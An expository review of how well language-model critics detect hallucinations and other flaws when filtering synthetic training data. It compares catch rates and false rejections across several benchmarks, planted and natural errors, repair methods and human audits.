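A critic can look for hallucinations by comparing an answer with its source passage or with facts the critic learned in training. *Mycelium* (Belikova and Rykov, 2026), a study of hallucination benchmarks, separates faithfulness to a source from factuality, because an answer can have either without the other. For example, an answer that repeats a wrong opening date from a passage about the Harrow Street baths is faithful to the passage but false.

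### With a source and without one

A critic that has the passage can find the relevant sentence and compare it with the claim, but a critic without the passage may not have learned the fact. For example, an answer might say "The baths opened in 1918" when the true year is 1908. Either year is believable for a municipal bathhouse, and a generator's inventions usually sound plausible because it writes by predicting likely words. A lenient critic will accept the answer, while a strict one will reject whatever it can't confirm, including true answers about obscure subjects.

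The critic may also have learned the same misconception as the generator, because language models train on much of the same text. It would then approve the false answer and reject the true one.

A hypothetical example shows how this limits a filter. Suppose a critic knows 60% of the relevant facts, has 5% wrong in the same way as the generator, and knows nothing about the other 35%. If it passes all answers about facts it doesn't know, it catches 60% of the false answers and rejects 5% of the true ones. If it rejects those answers instead, it catches 95% of the false answers but also rejects 40% of the true ones. A stricter prompt makes the critic reject more answers, both true and false, without adding to its knowledge, whereas a source passage gives it new information.

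### Missed errors in 2024

*Evaluating LLMs at Detecting Errors in LLM Responses* (Kamoi, Das and colleagues, 2024) introduced ReaLMistake, a benchmark built from errors that models had made on their own. GPT-4 and Llama 2 70B wrote 900 responses to three tasks: inventing a maths problem that meets several requirements, checking each part of a claim against supplied evidence, and answering factual questions, some of which contained factual errors, without a source. Fourteen faculty members and graduate students spent about 90 hours labelling the responses and found errors in about 62% of GPT-4's and 80% of Llama 2's.

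Twelve models then judged whether each response contained an error. The table gives results for GPT-4's responses to the two tasks that involve checking facts. The experts' figures come from 35 responses per task.

| Critic | Precision, evidence supplied | Catch rate, evidence supplied | Precision, no source | Catch rate, no source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (January 2024) | 95% | 12% | 88% | 13% |
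| Claude 3 Opus | 78% | 39% | 75% | 26% |
| Llama 2 70B | 62% | 83% | 65% | 79% |
| Human experts | 96% | 96% | 95% | 86% |

Models with higher general ratings tended to have higher precision and lower catch rates. On the evidence task, Llama 2 70B caught more errors than GPT-4, but its precision was about the same as the share of flawed responses. Its scores imply that it also rejected roughly 85% of the sound responses, so its verdicts barely separated flawed responses from sound ones. GPT-4 rejected only about 1% of the sound responses but missed most errors.

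GPT-4 did not do much better when given the evidence. The responses in that task were fact checks, so the critic had to detect mistakes such as skipping part of a claim. GPT-4 caught more of Llama 2's errors than of its own (55% with evidence and 62% without), perhaps because Llama 2's errors were cruder, or because models are worse at detecting the kinds of errors they make themselves.

Detection did not improve when Kamoi and colleagues took five verdicts from the same model, took a majority vote among models, or used written evaluation steps. Listing "error" before "no error" among the options raised the average catch rate by 16 or 27 percentage points, depending on the rest of the prompt, but such small changes barely affected the strongest models.

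### What current models catch

Newer models catch far more hallucinations, but some reject many sound answers. Liu and colleagues tested GPT-6-Sol and several decision models on three datasets of hallucinations. RAGTruth includes the source text, and its annotators marked statements that conflict with the source or lack support in it. In FAVABench and HADTest, the critic gets only the question and the answer. FAVABench contains ordinary ChatGPT and Llama answers in which people marked the errors. In HADTest, GPT-4o inserted a single error into each flawed answer. The table compares GPT-6-Sol with Perplexity's *pplx*, the most accurate decision model on most tasks.

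| Errors to find | Source supplied | Origin of errors | GPT-6-Sol: catch rate | GPT-6-Sol: false rejection rate | *pplx*: catch rate | *pplx*: false rejection rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unsupported or conflicting claims (RAGTruth) | Yes | Natural | 94% | 29% | 69% | 3% |
| Claims that contradict known facts (FAVABench) | No | Natural | 83% | 48% | 72% | 42% |
| Claims that contradict known facts (HADTest) | No | Planted | 72% | 12% | 59% | 6% |
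| Invented or unverifiable claims (FAVABench) | No | Natural | 59% | 22% | 44% | 16% |
| Invented or unverifiable claims (HADTest) | No | Planted | 92% | 7% | 92% | 3% |

On RAGTruth the two models have the same balanced accuracy, 82.7%, but they would filter data differently. Suppose 1,000 of 10,000 answers contain hallucinations. At their RAGTruth rates, GPT-6-Sol would remove about 940 of them along with 2,600 sound answers, and 0.9% of the remaining answers would contain hallucinations. *pplx* would remove about 685 along with 290 sound answers, and 3.5% of the rest would contain hallucinations. A developer might prefer GPT-6-Sol when more examples are easy to generate and *pplx* when data is scarce.

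Both models did worst on natural errors when they had no source to check against. When looking for factual contradictions, GPT-6-Sol rejected almost half of the error-free answers in FAVABench. It did much better on HADTest's planted fabrications, some of which are conspicuous, such as a "chromoflare device" listed with the airplane and the automobile among the important inventions of the 20th century. A critic can flag a supposedly famous device that never appeared in its training data, but a wrong date in an ordinary biography offers fewer clues. The datasets also differ in subject and length, so whether the errors were natural or planted may not explain the whole gap.

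Subtle or isolated errors are the hardest to catch. On RAGTruth, GPT-6-Sol caught 95% of the answers with an evident error but 78% of those with only subtle ones, while *pplx* caught 71% and 42%. *pplx* also caught 96% of answers with three or more marked passages but only 57% of those with one. Its balanced accuracy was 85% on answers by Llama 2 and Mistral 7B but 54%, close to guessing, on those by GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. GPT-6-Sol had no such drop. A critic like *pplx* that was tested on a weak generator's output could therefore fail when a developer switches to a stronger generator.

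Critics' stated confidence only partly identifies their mistakes. GPT-6-Sol reported at least 90% confidence in 88% of its verdicts, and those verdicts included 69% of its errors. Confidence was still useful for choosing which items to check with a second model. When *pplx* passed the fifth of RAGTruth items it was least certain about to *jev*, another decision model, balanced accuracy rose to 84.6%, at a little over 1% of GPT-6-Sol's cost.

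Results on more specialised material vary widely. *Delulu* (2026) tested judges on code completions, showed them the surrounding code, and labelled the completions by running the code and having people review it. Claude Opus 4.5 missed about 6% of the hallucinated completions, and the stronger judges accepted at least 89% of the correct ones. Claude Opus 4.5 classified both the correct and the hallucinated version correctly in 92.1% of 1,951 samples, compared with 52.3% for GPT-4o mini.

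*HalluPeer* (Lin, Yao and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to plant errors in reviews of scientific papers, such as a false claim that a paper lacks a baseline. To find these errors, a critic has to separate factual claims from opinions and check the claims against a long paper. Fact-checking models trained on general text performed at about chance level when judging whole reviews. A detector trained only on HalluPeer's planted errors found every hallucination that experts had marked in real reviews. Training on planted errors can therefore help with real ones, but this result doesn't show how many sound reviews the detector would also flag.

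*Blending Human and LLM Expertise to Detect Hallucinations and Omissions* (2026) reports much worse results on a mental health chatbot's answers. GPT judges caught 9.3% of the hallucinations, and the same approach caught 1.6% on a second dataset. The published scores imply that about 90% of the answers they flagged on the first dataset were flawed, so, like GPT-4 on ReaLMistake, they flagged few answers but were usually right. OpenAI's o3, which checked for omissions instead, caught all of them, but only 18.6% of its flags were correct. The paper attributes the poor results to a lack of field-specific guidance. Identifying errors in therapeutic advice is also partly a matter of judgment, so a critic without the annotators' criteria may apply different ones.

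### Errors in long documents

He, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Are Large Language Models Reliable Reviewers?*, tested whether models notice errors in 973 Chinese financial documents, typically several thousand words long. GPT-4o planted the errors, and 4,123 remained after five experts checked them. Some violate general knowledge, such as the date 31 April. Spotting others requires financial knowledge, as when debt is confused with equity, or comparing passages, as when the text gives growth of 10.9% and a table gives 5.7%.

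Models had to quote the faulty sentence and name the type of error. Filtering only requires noticing that something is wrong, and the catch rates therefore understate how often the models did that.

| Critic | General knowledge: catch rate / precision | Financial knowledge: catch rate / precision | Reasoning: catch rate / precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 79% / 39% | 52% / 43% | 57% / 28% |
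| Qwen3-14B | 50% / 53% | 33% / 54% | 23% / 41% |
| Two finance students, on 100 documents | 61% / 83% | 45% / 85% | 44% / 85% |

GPT-4o caught more errors than the students, but most of its flags were wrong. For example, it flagged "2025" as an impossible date in a mention of a 2025 first-quarter report. It may also have had an advantage, because it wrote the errors and screened them before the experts did. GPT-5 was tested only on a smaller set of 56 English documents, where it caught 50% of the errors with 57% precision. These models are no longer the strongest available, so the results are better evidence of which errors are difficult to catch than of the best current catch rate.

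F1 scores fell from about 40% to 17% as documents grew from 2,500 to 50,000 words. Errors in the middle of a document were generally harder to find than those near the end. Searching for one error type per request, instead of all types at once, raised Qwen3-14B's catch rate from 40% to 50% but cut its precision from 46% to 21%. A filter that checks each item on a checklist in a separate request could likewise discard sound examples because of false alarms.

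### Critics that invent faults

Critics also reject sound work for faults that don't exist. Jin and Chen (2026) measured this in *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?* on more than 700 programming tasks, each with a correct program and a buggy one. Five models judged whether a program met its written requirement, without running it. They answered only yes or no under one prompt, added an explanation under another, and under a third gave an explanation and a corrected program whenever the answer was no.

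The table shows the share of correct programs that each model rejected on MBPP, one of the three benchmarks.

| Model | Verdict only | Verdict and explanation | Verdict, explanation and fix |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 35.9% | 74.1% | 87.9% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 34.7% | 35.1% | 39.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 58.5% | 55.7% | 62.3% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 74.7% | 91.9% | 88.2% |
| Mistral Small 3.1 24B | 60.9% | 47.8% | 74.3% |

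Asking for a fix made every model reject more correct programs than the plain prompt did, on all three benchmarks. Asking only for an explanation had mixed effects. The extra rejections brought little benefit on MBPP, where every model already caught about 90% or more of the buggy programs with the plain prompt. GPT-4o's catch rate rose from 96% to 100% when it also had to give an explanation, but its false rejection rate doubled.

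The models gave their verdict before explaining it, so these results don't show that reasoning before a verdict is harmful. However, the request to describe and fix a fault may have made "no" a more likely answer. A safer design for a filter is to ask for the verdict alone, then request a repair in a separate call only for rejected examples.

Jin and Chen sorted the stated reasons for 4,190 false rejections. Nearly half (48%) were broad claims of faulty logic, often without giving an input that would make the program fail. Another 14% cited requirements that the task didn't contain, 13% alleged errors at boundary values, and 12% misread the requirement. Jin and Chen acknowledge that short task descriptions can allow more than one correct behaviour, so some of the rejections may be defensible.

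When models correctly rejected a buggy program, they usually described the symptom correctly, such as a wrong output, but they identified the type of bug in only 38 to 75% of cases, depending on the model and benchmark. A generator that revises its code based on these explanations may therefore change the wrong part.

Jin and Chen then ran the original program and the proposed fix on the benchmark's tests and on extra tests written by GPT-4o. If the original passed and the fix changed nothing or made things worse, they overturned the rejection. Averaged over the five models, false rejections on MBPP fell from 69% to 29%, and the share of buggy programs accepted rose only slightly. But this method depends on good tests, and a developer who has them could run them on the original program without consulting a critic.

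Critics can also be too strict when they have a source passage to check against. In *InFi-Check*, Bai, Si and colleagues (2026) gave models a document and a claim, and had them either name one of six types of error or report none. GPT-5 wrongly rejected 59% of the error-free claims, compared with 15% for GPT-4o and 20% for o3. Adding an example to the prompt did not help GPT-5. On another dataset, where they reduced the verdicts to error or no error, GPT-5 had the highest balanced accuracy of the general-purpose models, 76.5%, when the prompt contained no example. With one example, DeepSeek-V3.2 did slightly better, at 77.1%. GPT-5's strictness on the first dataset may therefore be partly due to the longer list of errors or to the particular claims.

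### Changes of wording, format and length

A filter should give the same verdict on two versions of an example that differ only in spacing. Dev, Sloan and colleagues (2026), in *Judge Reliability Harness*, built a tool that tests this by altering responses and comparing a judge's verdicts with the expected ones. Some changes preserve the meaning, such as adding blank lines, paraphrasing or lengthening the response, while others reverse the correct verdict. The researchers tested GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Llama 4 Maverick, mostly on judging whether responses were harmful and grading school essays, not on detecting hallucinations.

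The table gives the average share of expected verdicts on two sets with yes-or-no answers, HarmBench and FORTRESS.

| Change to the response | HarmBench | FORTRESS |
|---|---|---|
| None, repeated judgment | 68% | 83% |
| Spacing or indentation | 50–62% | 73–83% |
| Paraphrase | 72% | 58% |
| Longer version | 77% | 65% |
| Rewritten to reverse the correct verdict | 63% | 50% |

Spacing caused more trouble than paraphrasing on HarmBench, but less on FORTRESS. With about ten examples per test, one changed verdict moves a model's score by roughly ten percentage points, so the order of the rows is uncertain. The last row is more worrying for a filter because the judges often kept their verdict when the response changed from acceptable to unacceptable or vice versa.

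Judges did worse on the essays, which they had to rate from 1 to 6. They gave the expected score to 60% of the paraphrased essays but only 38% of those repeated unchanged. Repeating an essay is unlikely to disrupt judges more than paraphrasing it, so the low figures probably reflect disagreement with the reference scores as well as instability. To measure instability alone, a developer can compare a critic's verdict on each altered example with its own verdict on the original. Removing irregular spacing before the critic reads the examples is a simple precaution.

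### Predicting a filter's performance from a benchmark

Belikova and Rykov argue that a detection score depends on both the detector and the benchmark. One reason is that a catch rate is an average over types of error, weighted by how common each type is in the benchmark. On RAGTruth, 8% of the flawed answers had only subtle errors. If half did, and the catch rate for each type stayed the same, GPT-6-Sol's overall rate would fall from 94% to about 87%, and *pplx*'s from 69% to about 57%. Developers can make this adjustment for their own generator if a benchmark reports catch rates by type and they know roughly what mix of errors the generator makes.

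A small error rate per sentence can become a large one per answer. If a critic wrongly flags 1% of sound sentences and its mistakes are independent, a filter that discards an answer for any flagged sentence would reject 26% of sound 30-sentence answers. Scores for locating errors are less relevant, since a filter usually removes the whole example. People also disagree about where an error begins and ends. When Belikova and Rykov compared the passages one annotator marked with those marked by a majority of the others, the F1 for exact matches was only 0.29.

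Precision depends on the share of flawed examples, so developers also have to recalculate it for their own data. GPT-4's 95% precision on ReaLMistake's evidence task came from a set in which 63% of the responses were flawed. With the same catch and false rejection rates, its precision would be about 37% in a dataset with 5% flawed examples. The false rejection rate may also change if the sound examples are longer, more obscure or more technical than those in the benchmark.

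Wrong labels can make a good critic look bad. If a share e of the supposedly sound examples actually contain errors, the critic rejects them at its catch rate R instead of its false rejection rate F, so the benchmark reports:

measured false rejection rate = (1 − e)F + eR

With R = 90%, F = 10% and e = 10%, the measured false rejection rate is 18%. Missed annotations could therefore explain some of GPT-6-Sol's 48% rate on FAVABench, but probably not most of it. For its true rate there to be 12%, as on HADTest, about half of the answers that annotators marked as error-free would have to contain factual errors.

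## Experiments that plant known flaws in synthetic data

Labelling errors is easier when researchers insert them deliberately, because they don't have to search thousands of examples for mistakes. They take a sound example, change one thing and record the change. For instance, they might replace 1908 with 1918 in the answer "The baths opened in 1908" and save the result as flawed. If they alter 1,000 examples and the critic rejects 700, its catch rate is 70%. ConInstruct's conflicts and HADTest's false claims came from this method. It can also test a complete filter, including its thresholds and repair steps.

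*From Twisted Facts to Rogue Agents* (2026), a hallucination benchmark, gives the usual reasons for planting errors: natural hallucinations are fairly rare, appear unpredictably, differ between models and are expensive to label. Researchers who plant errors also know exactly which words are wrong, and can create hundreds of examples of a flaw that a generator seldom produces.

A good experiment includes an unaltered copy of each example. In *Auditing AI peer reviewers* (2026), AI reviewers read a clean copy of each scientific paper and three altered copies with four planted errors each, ranging from subtle to blatant. The clean copy shows how often a reviewer reports errors that nobody planted. If a critic rejects both the clean and the altered copy of an example, the planted error may not have caused the rejection.

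### A filter for questions and answers

Bhattacharjee and colleagues tested this kind of filter on synthetic questions and answers. They used 1,500 passages, 500 each from commercial contracts, biomedical abstracts and Wikipedia. Three Qwen3 generators, with 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters, each produced about 8,000 examples from these passages. The researchers planted flaws in about 20% of the examples. Some had answers that contradicted the passage, strayed into material from the generator's training, or belonged to the wrong subject area, and others had poor instructions.

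Two critics then judged every example. One checked the answer's claims against the saved passage, and the other scored the quality of the instruction and answer without seeing the passage. An example had to pass both. The table gives catch rates before any repair for critics with 14 and 35 billion parameters.

| Generator | Critic | Contradicts the passage | Drifts into outside knowledge | Wrong subject area | Poor instruction |
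|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7B | 14B | 20% | 17% | 27% | 24% |
| 1.7B | 35B | 30% | 34% | 37% | 26% |
| 4B | 14B | 82% | 48% | 86% | 34% |
| 4B | 35B | 83% | 50% | 82% | 31% |
| 8B | 14B | 89% | 77% | 88% | 42% |
| 8B | 35B | 90% | 78% | 85% | 28% |

With the two larger generators, the filter caught 82–90% of contradictions but only 28–42% of poor instructions. Bhattacharjee and colleagues explain that a critic can find a contradiction by comparing the answer with the passage, but has to reason about an instruction's intent to judge it. The larger critic was no better at judging instructions.

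However, these rates probably count only rejections by the critic that checks claims. For the 1.7B generator and the 14B critic, no rate in the table exceeds 27%, yet the paper reports that the filter caught 67% of that generator's planted flaws overall and 74% of its poor instructions. The higher figures make sense if they count rejections by either critic. In that case, the low rates for poor instructions mostly show that the claim checker doesn't examine instructions, and the quality critic caught many of the examples that the claim checker missed. The paper describes poor instructions as hard for both critics to catch, which doesn't fit the 74% figure.

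The low rates for the 1.7B generator need another explanation, because the critics were the same. Bhattacharjee and colleagues suggest that larger generators write inventions that are easier to detect. The small generator may also have failed to produce the flaws it was supposed to contain. The 14B claim checker rejected about 20% of all its examples and 17–27% of those with planted flaws, so it hardly distinguished between the two groups. If only a share v of the insertions worked, the experiment would report:

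measured catch rate = vR + (1 − v)F

Here R is the true catch rate and F is the false rejection rate. A critic with R = 85% and F = 15% would appear to catch only 50% of the flaws if half the insertions had failed. The paper reports no check that each insertion worked.

Planted errors in medical tasks also vary widely in how hard they are to detect. *Can LLM Judges Catch Unsafe Clinical Actions?* (2026) compared judges' verdicts on faulty and unaltered records of AI agents at work. On a discrimination score where 0 means the verdicts did not differ, judges reached 0.83–0.93 for errors in patient identifiers, doses, units and codes, but only 0.45–0.74 for missing steps and misused clinical evidence. Some judges seemed to recognise an error without treating it as a reason to flag the record, so a filter prompt should specify which errors require rejection.

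### What the two critics rejected

Bhattacharjee and colleagues found little overlap between the examples that the quality critic and the claim checker rejected, and concluded that a filter needs both. With the 35B critic, both rejected only 28–32% of the examples that at least one rejected. But much of the low overlap arose because the quality critic rejected far more of the data (51–60%) than the claim checker did (26–28%).

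The quality critic also rejected 68–77% of the examples that the claim checker rejected, compared with the 51–60% expected if their verdicts were unrelated. Adding the claim checker to the quality critic removed only another 6.5–8.5% of the data. Those extra rejections could still be valuable, since a well-written answer can contradict its passage.

Both critics together also rejected many examples without planted flaws. With the 14B critic, they rejected 29% of such examples from the 8B generator and 40% of those from the 1.7B generator before repair. Most of the rejected examples from the 8B generator had no planted flaw (roughly 1,880, compared with 1,440 that did).

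Some of these rejections were correct, because the generators also made mistakes of their own. If 15% of the unplanted examples had natural flaws and the critics caught 80% of them, correct rejections would account for 12 of the 29 percentage points, and the false rejection rate among sound examples would be about 20%. Nobody labelled the unplanted examples, so the experiment can measure how many planted flaws the filter catches but not how many sound examples it rejects. Measuring that would require people to read at least a sample of the rejected unplanted examples.

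### Repair and plain retry

Bhattacharjee and colleagues compared two ways of recovering rejected examples. In plain retry, the generator answers the same prompt again, up to five times. In adaptive repair, the fix depends on the type of failure. For the 8B generator, the filter alone accepted 58% of the examples. Plain retry raised this to 72%, and adaptive repair to 88.5%.

They also report that the adaptive method caught 89.3% of the planted flaws and plain retry caught 48.7%. These figures can't measure the same thing, because the 89.3% must include examples that the critics rejected at first and accepted after repair. The 8B generator wrote 8,039 examples, about 1,600 of them with planted flaws, and the adaptive method finally rejected only 925. Even if all 925 had planted flaws, that would be 58% of the planted flaws.

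The 48.7% figure for plain retry, by contrast, is consistent with a count of final rejections. If retry rejected 48.7% of the planted examples and the reported 22.1% of the others, it would have rejected about 2,200 in total, close to the 28% of examples it actually discarded. The gap between 89.3% and 48.7% is therefore not evidence that adaptive repair detects more flaws.

Neither figure measures how many flaws remained in the accepted data. At least 680 of the roughly 1,600 planted examples passed under the adaptive method, in their original or a repaired form. A repaired answer may no longer contain the planted flaw, or the critic may have missed it in the new version. Someone would have to read the accepted repairs to find out. Of the answers that passed the claim check after repair, 45–51% then failed the quality check.

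### A test on errors nobody planted

Bhattacharjee and colleagues also tested critics on natural errors, using 3,507 replies from FaithDial, a dataset of conversations about Wikipedia passages. Dziri, Kamalloo and colleagues (*FaithDial*, 2022) built the dataset by having people audit and correct an older one, in which one person answered another's questions from a passage. Of the original answers, 20.9% were faithful to the passage and 71.4% contained hallucinations. For example, one person who was given a definition of surfing replied that they loved to surf.

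The paper's precision and recall are calculated with faithful replies as the positive class, so recall is the share of faithful replies that a critic keeps, not the share of unfaithful replies that it catches. The paper's wording sometimes suggests that the critics are detecting failures, but its figures show otherwise. It reports that only 14–45% of faithful replies passed the quality critic, which is the same range as that critic's recall.

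The precision scores confirm this. One critic had a recall of 98.1% and a precision of 29.1%. Even if it had marked every reply as positive, at most about 30% of the test replies could have been positives. That is consistent with the share of faithful replies in the original data, but not with the much larger share of hallucinated ones.

The table therefore uses one minus recall as the false rejection rate. The catch rates are estimates that assume 20.9% of the test replies were faithful, as in the original dataset. All rows show results for the 35B critic.

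| Method | Faithful replies rejected | Unfaithful share of kept replies | Estimated catch rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claim check with the original passage | 36% | 41% | 88% |
| Claim check with a retrieved passage | 39% | 43% | 88% |
| Yes-or-no checklist with the original passage | 35% | 31% | 92% |
| One overall score with the original passage | 6% | 67% | 50% |
| Quality score without a passage | 86% | 73% | 90% |

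The claim check cut the unfaithful share of replies from about 79% to 41%, but it also discarded more than a third of the faithful ones. The quality critic, which had no passage to compare replies with, rejected faithful replies almost as often as unfaithful ones, so its high catch rate came from rejecting nearly everything.

Saving the original passage worked only slightly better than retrieving a suitable one afterwards, and with the 14B critic the retrieved passage gave the higher F1 (0.51 against 0.49). The checklist had a higher F1 than the claim check at all three critic sizes, though a different threshold might change that ranking.

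FaithDial is also an unusual test for a synthetic data filter, because people wrote the unfaithful replies. Those people often added opinions and personal experiences, while a model generating questions about contracts is more likely to invent a clause or misstate a date.

### The effect on the trained model

To see whether filtering improved training, Bhattacharjee and colleagues trained a Qwen3 model with 4 billion parameters on each version of the data and tested it on 1,400 new instructions. They measured ROUGE-L, which runs from 0 to 1 and is higher when an output shares longer sequences of words with a reference answer. Filtering with both critics raised the score by 0.016 for data from the 1.7B generator (from 0.523 to 0.539), but by only 0.003 for data from the 4B and 8B generators. Replacing the 1.7B generator with the 8B one, without filtering, raised the score by 0.051.

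Adding repaired examples didn't reliably help. With the 8B generator, the model trained on filtered and repaired data scored 0.559, while the one trained on unfiltered data scored 0.573. Bhattacharjee and colleagues caution that differences this small may be noise. They also suggest that training on only about 3,000 examples per condition may have hidden the benefits of filtering.

ROUGE-L is a weak measure of these flaws. An answer that gives 1918 instead of 1908 scores almost as well as the correct one because nearly all the words match. The trained model could therefore have become more accurate without a visible change in its score. The separate measure of faithfulness also relies on text similarity, so it has much the same weakness.

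The generators, the critics and the trained model all came from the Qwen family, so the critics may have missed some errors because they tend to make the same mistakes as the generators. Bhattacharjee and colleagues call for tests on other model families, where the results may differ.

### Near-perfect results on tool responses

A critic can do much better when it has explicit rules to check. In *SynthTools*, Castellani, Ye and colleagues (2025) used language models to invent software tools and simulate their responses, to help train AI agents. A critic judged whether each simulated response was correct, given the tool's specification and the call to the tool. It was right in 680 of 698 cases, or 97%.

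That accuracy does not measure what share of errors the critic catches. In the 498 cases where the correct response was already known, the simulator had given it about 98% of the time. A critic that approved everything would have scored about 98% on those cases, slightly more than the actual critic's 97%. The cases contained only about ten errors, too few to measure the critic's catch rate well.

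The other 200 cases are more informative. Castellani and colleagues deliberately mismatched calls and responses, for example by pairing a successful response with a call whose start date fell after its end date. They wrote two or three faulty pairs of each type for every valid pair, so at least about 130 of the 200 were faulty. The critic made three mistakes, so even if all three were missed faults, it caught about 98% of the faulty pairs.

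These faults were easier to identify than a poor instruction or an invented fact in an essay, because the specification states which inputs are valid and the critic only has to apply it. Castellani and colleagues had also refined the critic on hand-written cases until it reliably detected each type of error, then tested it on similar types. The result shows that a well-prepared critic can enforce documented rules, but not how well it would catch mistakes that nobody anticipated.

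In a larger run, the same critic judged about 14% of simulated responses to be wrong. Because those responses had no known answers, the run doesn't measure what share of the simulator's own mistakes the critic catches.

### Do planted flaws resemble natural ones?

Venkat and Anjali (2026), in *Does a Governed Confidence Score Know When a Text-to-SQL Answer Is Right?*, compared planted and natural errors in one system, which used GPT-5.1 to answer questions by querying databases. The system showed or withheld each answer based on a confidence score that combined automatic checks, a critic's verdicts and the agreement among five sampled answers. The researchers planted eight types of error in correct answers, 60 of each.

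The system withheld every answer with an error that a program could check, such as a reference to a nonexistent table. It withheld 70–90% of those with errors that required the critic to detect, such as a wrong time period. But it withheld only 43.7% of the wrong answers that GPT-5.1 had produced on its own. It also withheld 35.7% of the correct answers, so it was only slightly more likely to withhold these wrong answers than correct ones.

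The results on planted errors overstate the system's success, because it had already withheld 33–42% of the same answers before anyone altered them. Of the answers it had previously shown, it withheld 70–91% after they were given an error that needed the critic to detect. The gap between planted and natural errors therefore remains after this correction.

Labelling errors also explain little of the gap. A language model labelled the natural answers as right or wrong, and a second version of the labels changed 114 from wrong to right. If all 114 were right, and the system withheld them as often as other correct answers, its catch rate on the remaining errors would still be only about 47%.

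Natural errors may be harder to catch than planted ones because they are often consistent misunderstandings. Venkat and Anjali give the example of counting the sites in a state by searching a location column. The query returns 2 instead of 213 because the organisation stopped filling in that column years ago. Every sampled answer can contain the same mistake, and a critic without knowledge of the organisation has no basis for flagging it. Venkat and Anjali conclude that tests with planted errors overstate how well critics detect real ones, and that researchers should report results on both kinds.

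*HALLMARK* (2026), a benchmark for checking citations, shows a smaller gap in the same direction. GPT-5.1 detected 85% of the false citations made by altering genuine ones and 66% of those generated by language models. The benchmark has only about 5 to 20 real cases of each type, too few to tell whether its synthetic citations are equivalent to real errors.

A detector trained on planted errors can still find natural ones, as Lin and colleagues showed with scientific reviews. Their detector caught all 20 hallucinations in 1,161 real reviews, but it also wrongly flagged 22.1% of the other reviews (about 250), so only about 7% of its flags were correct. Twenty cases are also too few to estimate the catch rate precisely, since a detector with a true catch rate of 85% would find all 20 about 4% of the time.

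Planted errors may also be good enough for choosing between critics, even if they exaggerate how well each one works. *OptArgus* (Li, Guo and colleagues, 2026) tested two detectors on mathematical models of planning problems, using 484 correct models, 1,266 with planted errors and 6,292 written by language models. On the planted errors, the multi-agent detector's first diagnosis named the right broad category 77% of the time, against 72% for the single agent. The multi-agent detector also did better on natural errors, with an F1 of 0.62 against 0.52, and raised fewer false alarms on the correct models. The scores for planted and natural errors measure different things, so they don't show how much harder the natural errors were.

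Researchers can sometimes measure how closely planted errors resemble a model's own mistakes. *Synthetic Error Injection Fails to Elicit Self-Correction In Language Models* (2025) examined 100 multiplication exercises in which a model had made a mistake. The researchers cut each exercise off just before the first mistake and drew 10,000 planted errors for the next step. Nearly all of the model's own mistakes appeared among them. This comparison works for arithmetic because two wrong steps can match exactly, but two invented facts in prose rarely have the same wording.

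Reweighting catch rates by type of flaw, as with RAGTruth, corrects for differences in how common each type is among planted and natural flaws, but not for differences in how hard they are to catch. With the 8B generator and the 14B critic, the four catch rates in Bhattacharjee and colleagues' experiment average 74%. They would average 55% if 70% of the flaws were poor instructions and each of the other three types made up 10%. The true rate would be lower still if natural flaws of each type were harder to catch than planted ones, as they were in the database experiment and may be here.

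Belikova and Rykov describe an intermediate, "semi-natural" approach in which researchers create conditions that make hallucination more likely and keep the resulting errors. For example, a developer could delete the opening date from the passage about the Harrow Street baths and ask the generator when they opened. Any year it gives is unsupported, so labeling the error takes little more work than labeling a planted one, but the detail and its wording come from the generator.

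## Human checks of filters in use

Planted flaws test a critic on errors that researchers chose. To learn how a filter handles the errors its generator makes, people have to read examples from a real project and compare their verdicts with the critic's. Published checks tend to be small, and several cover test questions instead of training data, though the critic's task is much the same.

### Reading kept examples, rejected examples or both

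A check can measure only the errors that could appear in its sample. Suppose a generator writes 1,000 examples, 200 of them flawed. A lenient filter keeps 760 sound examples and 40 flawed ones, while a strict filter keeps 380 sound examples and 20 flawed ones. Someone who reads only the kept examples will find that 5% are flawed in both cases. But the lenient filter discards 40 sound examples and the strict one discards 420, and no sample of kept examples, however large, can reveal those losses. Reading only rejected examples gives the filter's precision but can't reveal the flaws that got through.

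With samples from both groups, a developer can calculate both rates. If the filter keeps K examples, of which a share a is flawed, and rejects J examples, of which a share b is flawed, then:

catch rate = Jb / (Jb + Ka)

false rejection rate = J(1 − b) / [J(1 − b) + K(1 − a)]

For example, if 1% of 8,600 kept examples and 20% of 1,400 rejected ones are flawed, the catch rate is 77% and the false rejection rate is 12%. The estimated catch rate depends heavily on the few flawed examples that people find among those kept. If they read 100 kept examples and find three flawed ones instead of one, the estimate drops from 77% to 52%. Most of the reading should therefore go into the kept examples, even though a larger share of the rejected ones are flawed.

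*Mitigating Hallucinations in Medical Question Answering on ESC Cardiology Guidelines* (2026) describes a system that checks its own medical answers. Experts confirmed 59 hallucinations, but they had audited only questions that the system flagged in at least one run, so a catch rate based on those 59 leaves out every hallucination that the system never flagged. The researchers therefore had experts examine accepted claims separately, to put an upper limit on how many errors those claims could contain.

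### Flaws left in preference data

In *Dual Optimal*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2026) used a critic model and human reviewers to check PersonaKnob, a dataset of 1,551 preference examples. Each example contains a scenario with a question, a good reference answer and two to four worse answers. Each worse answer should fail on exactly one trait, such as empathy or trustworthiness. A small critic, GPT-4.1-nano, checked every example, and the program regenerated any that failed the check. Four graduate students then reviewed the examples in separate batches.

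The paper reports that these two stages together removed 8.8% of the examples, but this figure appears to cover only the students' rejections. The students reviewed 1,700 examples and passed 91.2%, or about 1,550, which is almost exactly the size of the finished dataset. In that case, the critic had approved all of the 8.8% before the students rejected them.

Another graduate student and a different model, GLM-5-Turbo, then audited a random sample of the accepted examples. The paper doesn't give the sample size.

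| Flaw in an accepted example | Human auditor | Model auditor |
|---|---|---|
| Unrealistic or self-contradictory scenario | 2.4% | 5.6% |
| Reference answer that distorts the scenario | 3.5% | 7.4% |
| Worse answer that gives no useful contrast | 4.9% | 8.8% |
| Total, if no example has two of these flaws | 10.8% | 21.8% |

The total of 10.8% from the human check is an upper bound, because one example can have more than one flaw. If the flaws overlapped completely, only 4.9% of the examples would be affected. Wang and colleagues call all three flaws hallucinations, but a worse answer without useful contrast is neither a hallucination nor a contradiction in the usual sense. Without that flaw, the total is at most 5.9%.

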